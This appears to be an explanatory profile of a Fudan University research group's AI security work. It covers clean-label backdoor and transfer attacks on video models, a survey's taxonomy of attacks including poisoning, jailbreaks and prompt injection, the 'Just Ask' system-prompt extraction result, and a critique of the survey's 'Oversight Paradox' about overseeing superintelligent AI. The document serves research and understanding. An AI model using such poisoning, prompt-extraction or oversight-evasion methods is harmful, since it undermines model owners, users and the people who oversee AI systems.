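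In the simplest version, the attacker also changes labels, so anyone who checks the data may notice a boxing match labelled "skiing". In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only videos that really show skiing, so every label stays correct. This is harder to spot but harder to make work, because the model can learn to recognise skiing from the snow and ignore the patch.

Datasets like CCV and FCVID are exposed to this kind of attack because they consist of videos uploaded by strangers. An annotator would correctly label a skiing video "skiing" even if it had an odd patch in the corner.

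Zhao and colleagues first tried an existing clean-label attack that other researchers had designed for images. They measured how often the trigger made a model assign an input from another category to the attacker's category:

| Test data | Success of the older attack |
|---|---|
| Small images, 10 categories | 78.2% |
| Small images, 100 categories | 43.7% |
| Larger images, 10 categories | 25.2% |
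| Videos, 10 categories | 47.2% |
| Videos, 101 categories | 1.1% |

They attributed the failure to the extra dimension of video, the high resolution, the many categories with few examples each, and the correct labels. The table supports some of these explanations better than others. With ten categories, the older attack did better on videos than on larger images, so video alone doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

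Their own attack succeeded 82.2% of the time on the hardest test, which used UCF-101, the collection of videos of 101 human actions that the first THUMOS contest had used. They had altered 30 training videos, about 0.3% of the total. Across ten target categories, the success rate ranged from 70.2% to 91.3%, while the older attack never exceeded 3.8%. On HMDB-51, a set with 51 actions, the new attack reached 81.0%. The models' accuracy on clean videos hardly changed.

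Most of the gain came from the trigger. An arbitrary fixed pattern had no effect on UCF-101. The researchers instead computed a pattern that a normally trained model already associates with the target category, and this alone raised the success rate to 61.1%. The attack requires knowledge of the model type and access to the training data, which is a strong assumption for a company's private system but a reasonable one for a public dataset and a well-known model.

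The abstract describes the attack as resistant to the best defenses of the time, but the experimental results were mixed. The attack still succeeded 56.3% of the time after random cropping and similar changes to the training videos, and a program that inspects finished models for backdoors failed to detect this one. But a filter that looks for unusual training examples removed 28 of the 30 altered videos. The authors replied that the attack still works more than 40% of the time with under 1% of the data poisoned. The 30 videos were already well under 1% of the data, though, so this doesn't show that the attack would work with the remaining two.

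The attack also worked less often on a model that receives only optical flow, a record of how points in the picture move from frame to frame. It succeeded 15.2% of the time on this model, compared with 68.5% on one that receives the color pictures and 54.7% on a combination of the two.

### Fooling video models through image models

*Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos* (2021) concerns an attacker who has no access to the video model but has an ordinary image-recognition model, many of which are free. An adversarial example made for one model often fools others too, which researchers call transfer. Earlier work had mostly studied transfer between models that take the same kind of input, and the 2021 paper tested it from image models to video models.

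The method alters each frame to move the image model's internal description of it away from that of the original, then reassembles the frames into a video. The researchers say this can work because image and video models pick up similar simple features, such as edges and textures.

On average, the attack succeeded 77.88% of the time on Kinetics-400, a large collection of videos showing 400 human actions, and 65.68% on UCF-101. These rates are not comparable with the backdoor's 82.2%. The backdoor had to produce one particular wrong answer, while this attack only pushes a description away from the original, so presumably any wrong answer counts as success. The backdoor also required tampering with the training data, which this attack doesn't.

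The result fits the group's 2015 finding that a few still frames are enough to identify most events. If video models also rely heavily on what single frames look like, changes that disrupt an image model's processing of those frames have a good chance of disrupting the video model too.

### Video recognition or new colleagues?

The work most likely combined Fudan's knowledge of video with knowledge of attacks that came largely from the University of Melbourne, though author lists can't show who first proposed the idea. The 2019 and 2020 papers are about video recognition, which had been Jiang's subject for more than a decade, and the 2020 paper cites his network for FCVID as background. Ma, then at Melbourne, had already published on adversarial examples in 2018 without Jiang. James Bailey, also at Melbourne, co-wrote that paper and the two with Jiang.

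Ma later moved to Fudan and has co-written many of Jiang's safety papers. Jiang has also worked on safety without Ma. Fudan University lists papers from 2025 and 2026 by Zhipeng Wei, Jingjing Chen, Jiang and others on how attacks transfer between models. Chen was already at Fudan in 2020 and co-wrote the backdoor paper. So the safety work doesn't depend on one colleague, although Ma's arrival probably explains much of its growth.

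The targets have changed along with the group's other research. In late 2025, dblp lists three papers by Jiang, Ma and others on attacks against vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. *FreezeVLA*, one of the three, is about attacks that make a robot freeze. A misread camera image can make a robot hurt someone, which is more serious than the nuisance a misread video clip usually causes.

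### The survey of large-model safety

*Safety at Scale*, the broadest statement of the group's approach, first appeared in February 2025. Ma, Gao and colleagues published an expanded version that September in *Foundations and Trends in Privacy and Security*. Ma is the first of the 48 authors. Thirteen of them, including the first ten, were at Fudan, and the others worked in countries including Australia, Singapore, the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan.

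The February version covers 390 technical papers. The authors searched by keyword for particular models and threats, and removed papers that weren't technical or weren't about safety. They sorted the rest by six types of model:

- Vision foundation models, which are general-purpose image models.
- Large language models.
- Vision-language pre-training models, which learn to match pictures with text.
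- Vision-language models, which can discuss a picture in words.
- Diffusion models, which generate images and video.
- Agents, which use a large model to carry out tasks.

They also distinguished ten types of attack:

| Attack | What the attacker does |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | Alters an input slightly so that the model misreads it |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden trigger |
| Poisoning | Tampers with the training data |
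| Jailbreak | Words a request so that the model ignores its safety training |
| Prompt injection | Slips instructions of their own into text the model processes |
| Energy-latency | Makes the model waste time and electricity |
| Membership inference | Finds out whether certain data was used in training |
| Data extraction | Gets the model to reveal its training data |
| Model extraction | Copies the model, for example by collecting its answers |
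| Agent attack | Manipulates a system that can take actions |

Nearly everything in the table requires a human attacker. Most of the survey is about security, though it has a part on safety alignment, which means training a model to behave as people want. It gives much less space to models that cause harm without anyone tampering with them.

About 60% of the 390 papers are on attacks and 40% on defenses. The authors call this imbalance concerning and want researchers to shift toward defense. The imbalance is greater in some areas. The survey lists eight papers on adversarial attacks against Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in pictures, and one on defending it. For large language models, it lists six papers on energy-latency attacks and no category of defenses against them. Still, the number of papers is only a rough measure of protection, since one good defense can stop many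 attacks, and it may take several papers to expose a defense that fails.

The paper argues that a practical defense should work on many kinds of models, require no access to their internals, use little computation, and adapt to new attacks without extensive retraining. Adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs by training it on them, can require too much computation. The paper also finds that researchers have neglected detection. Detecting an attack can trigger other protections, so the model doesn't have to withstand every attack on its own.

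Another gap is in what they call proactive defense, which means acting against an attacker before the attack succeeds. For instance, if someone tries to copy a model by collecting its answers, the owner could feed them answers that spoil the copy. But the owner must be sure who is copying, or honest users will get bad answers too.

The authors say the field needs more comprehensive safety tests. They ask companies to offer a dedicated safety API, a separate access point where outside researchers can attack commercial models without disrupting service for customers. They also want free, shared software for running such tests.

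Some of their demands go beyond security. They call current data practices "neither sustainable nor ethical" because companies train models on material from the web without the owners' consent. They want methods to trace whose data a model used and which model and user produced a given fake. They also argue that if someone sells AI-generated content, the people whose data contributed most should get a share of the profit, though they acknowledge that how to measure those contributions is an open research problem.

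For governments, the survey recommends international alliances, joint research, ways to share data across borders, safety competitions, and more consistent rules across countries. These proposals are general and don't specify which rules governments should adopt, or what they should do if a company refuses to let researchers test its models.

### Superintelligence and the "Oversight Paradox"

The survey discusses loss of human control in a short passage on safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It claims, "One system cannot be both superintelligent and trustworthy, like humans." It therefore suggests a second AI that watches the first and intervenes when necessary, but notes a problem it calls the Oversight Paradox. The overseer must be at least as capable as the system it watches, or it will miss things, but then it is also superintelligent and needs an overseer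 of its own.

The argument depends on the claim that an overseer must be as capable as the system it oversees, which is doubtful because checking work is often easier than doing it. A mathematician can verify a proof that they could never have found, and an accountant can catch a fraud without being smarter than the thief. A weaker overseer may also have advantages, such as access to the other system's internals or the power to block an action until a person approves it. But some harmful plans might look harmless to any weaker observer, and the paradox remains for those plans.

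The survey also suggests sending risky requests to a specialized part of the model, training the model against its own attacks on its safeguards, and building an awareness of harmful consequences into the model from the start. It presents these as research directions and describes the technical path as uncertain.

### The group's safety work in 2026

Jiang is an author of 30 papers from 2026 on Fudan University's list of the lab's publications. Judging by their titles, seven are about attacks on AI models, defenses, or fake media, so safety is a substantial part of his output but well under half of it.

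One of the seven, *Just Ask*, reports that AI coding agents can get leading language models to reveal their system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. Another, *NAP-Tuning*, is about making image-and-language models harder to fool. *FakeWorld 1.0* is a benchmark for several kinds of fake media, so the group is now building datasets for safety as it once did for video.

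Four of the seven papers are about attacks, two are about detecting fakes, and only one is about protecting a model from attacks. The survey had criticized the same imbalance a year earlier. But attack papers also help defenders by showing them what to fix, and a single year's list is a small sample.

### What Jiang says in his own name

Jiang's CV from Fudan University lists "trustworthy general artificial intelligence" (可信通用人工智能) among his research interests but doesn't define it. The texts he co-wrote use "trustworthy" in more than one sense. The survey's conclusion refers to "safe, robust and trustworthy" models, as if trustworthiness were separate from safety and robustness. *COSMO-RL*, a 2025 paper he co-wrote that is listed in dblp, has the subtitle "Towards Trustworthy LMRMs via Joint Safety and Stability", which presents safety and stability as the means of achieving trustworthiness.

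Judging from his research, he seems to mean by "trustworthy" that a system keeps working correctly when someone alters its inputs, poisons its data or tries to talk it into causing harm. That definition would make trustworthiness largely a matter of engineering and testing, and would leave open whether an AI that passes every test has goals that people should be comfortable with.

The term is also hard to reconcile with the survey's claim that no single system can be both superintelligent and trustworthy. If that claim is right, trustworthy general AI must either stay below superintelligence or consist of several systems that check each other. Jiang doesn't state a preference in his CV or these papers.

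He is the last author and a corresponding author of the survey, so he shares responsibility for its warnings and recommendations, though someone else may have written any particular sentence. He probably had less influence on *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety*, also from 2025, which has more than 80 authors and lists him near the end but not last.

None of these texts is a personal statement on AI risk, so they don't show whether Jiang himself expects people to lose control of AI, which danger he considers most urgent, or what laws he would support. He may well have discussed these questions in public, since a vice-president of a large Chinese university gives speeches and interviews.

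### Fudan's position on AI governance

Fudan as an institution has said more about governance. In July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, it announced the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. The university's president, Jin Li, directs the center and described its position a year later in a People's Daily interview, *Jin Li* (2026).

Jin named three main challenges. Computing power, leading models and skilled people are concentrated in a few countries and companies. Governments find it hard to balance security with development, and their rules differ. The world also has no widely accepted framework for governing AI. Jin also said that rules must not become barriers that a few technologically advanced countries impose on the rest.

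This differs in emphasis from the survey that Jiang co-signed. Both call for international cooperation, but the survey calls for it mainly so that researchers can find and fix weaknesses in AI models, while Jin talks more about giving poorer countries access to the technology. Jin does want scientists to assess risks accurately and businesses to consider safety throughout development and use. But the three challenges don't include loss of human control over AI, and Jin worries more that students will stop thinking independently.
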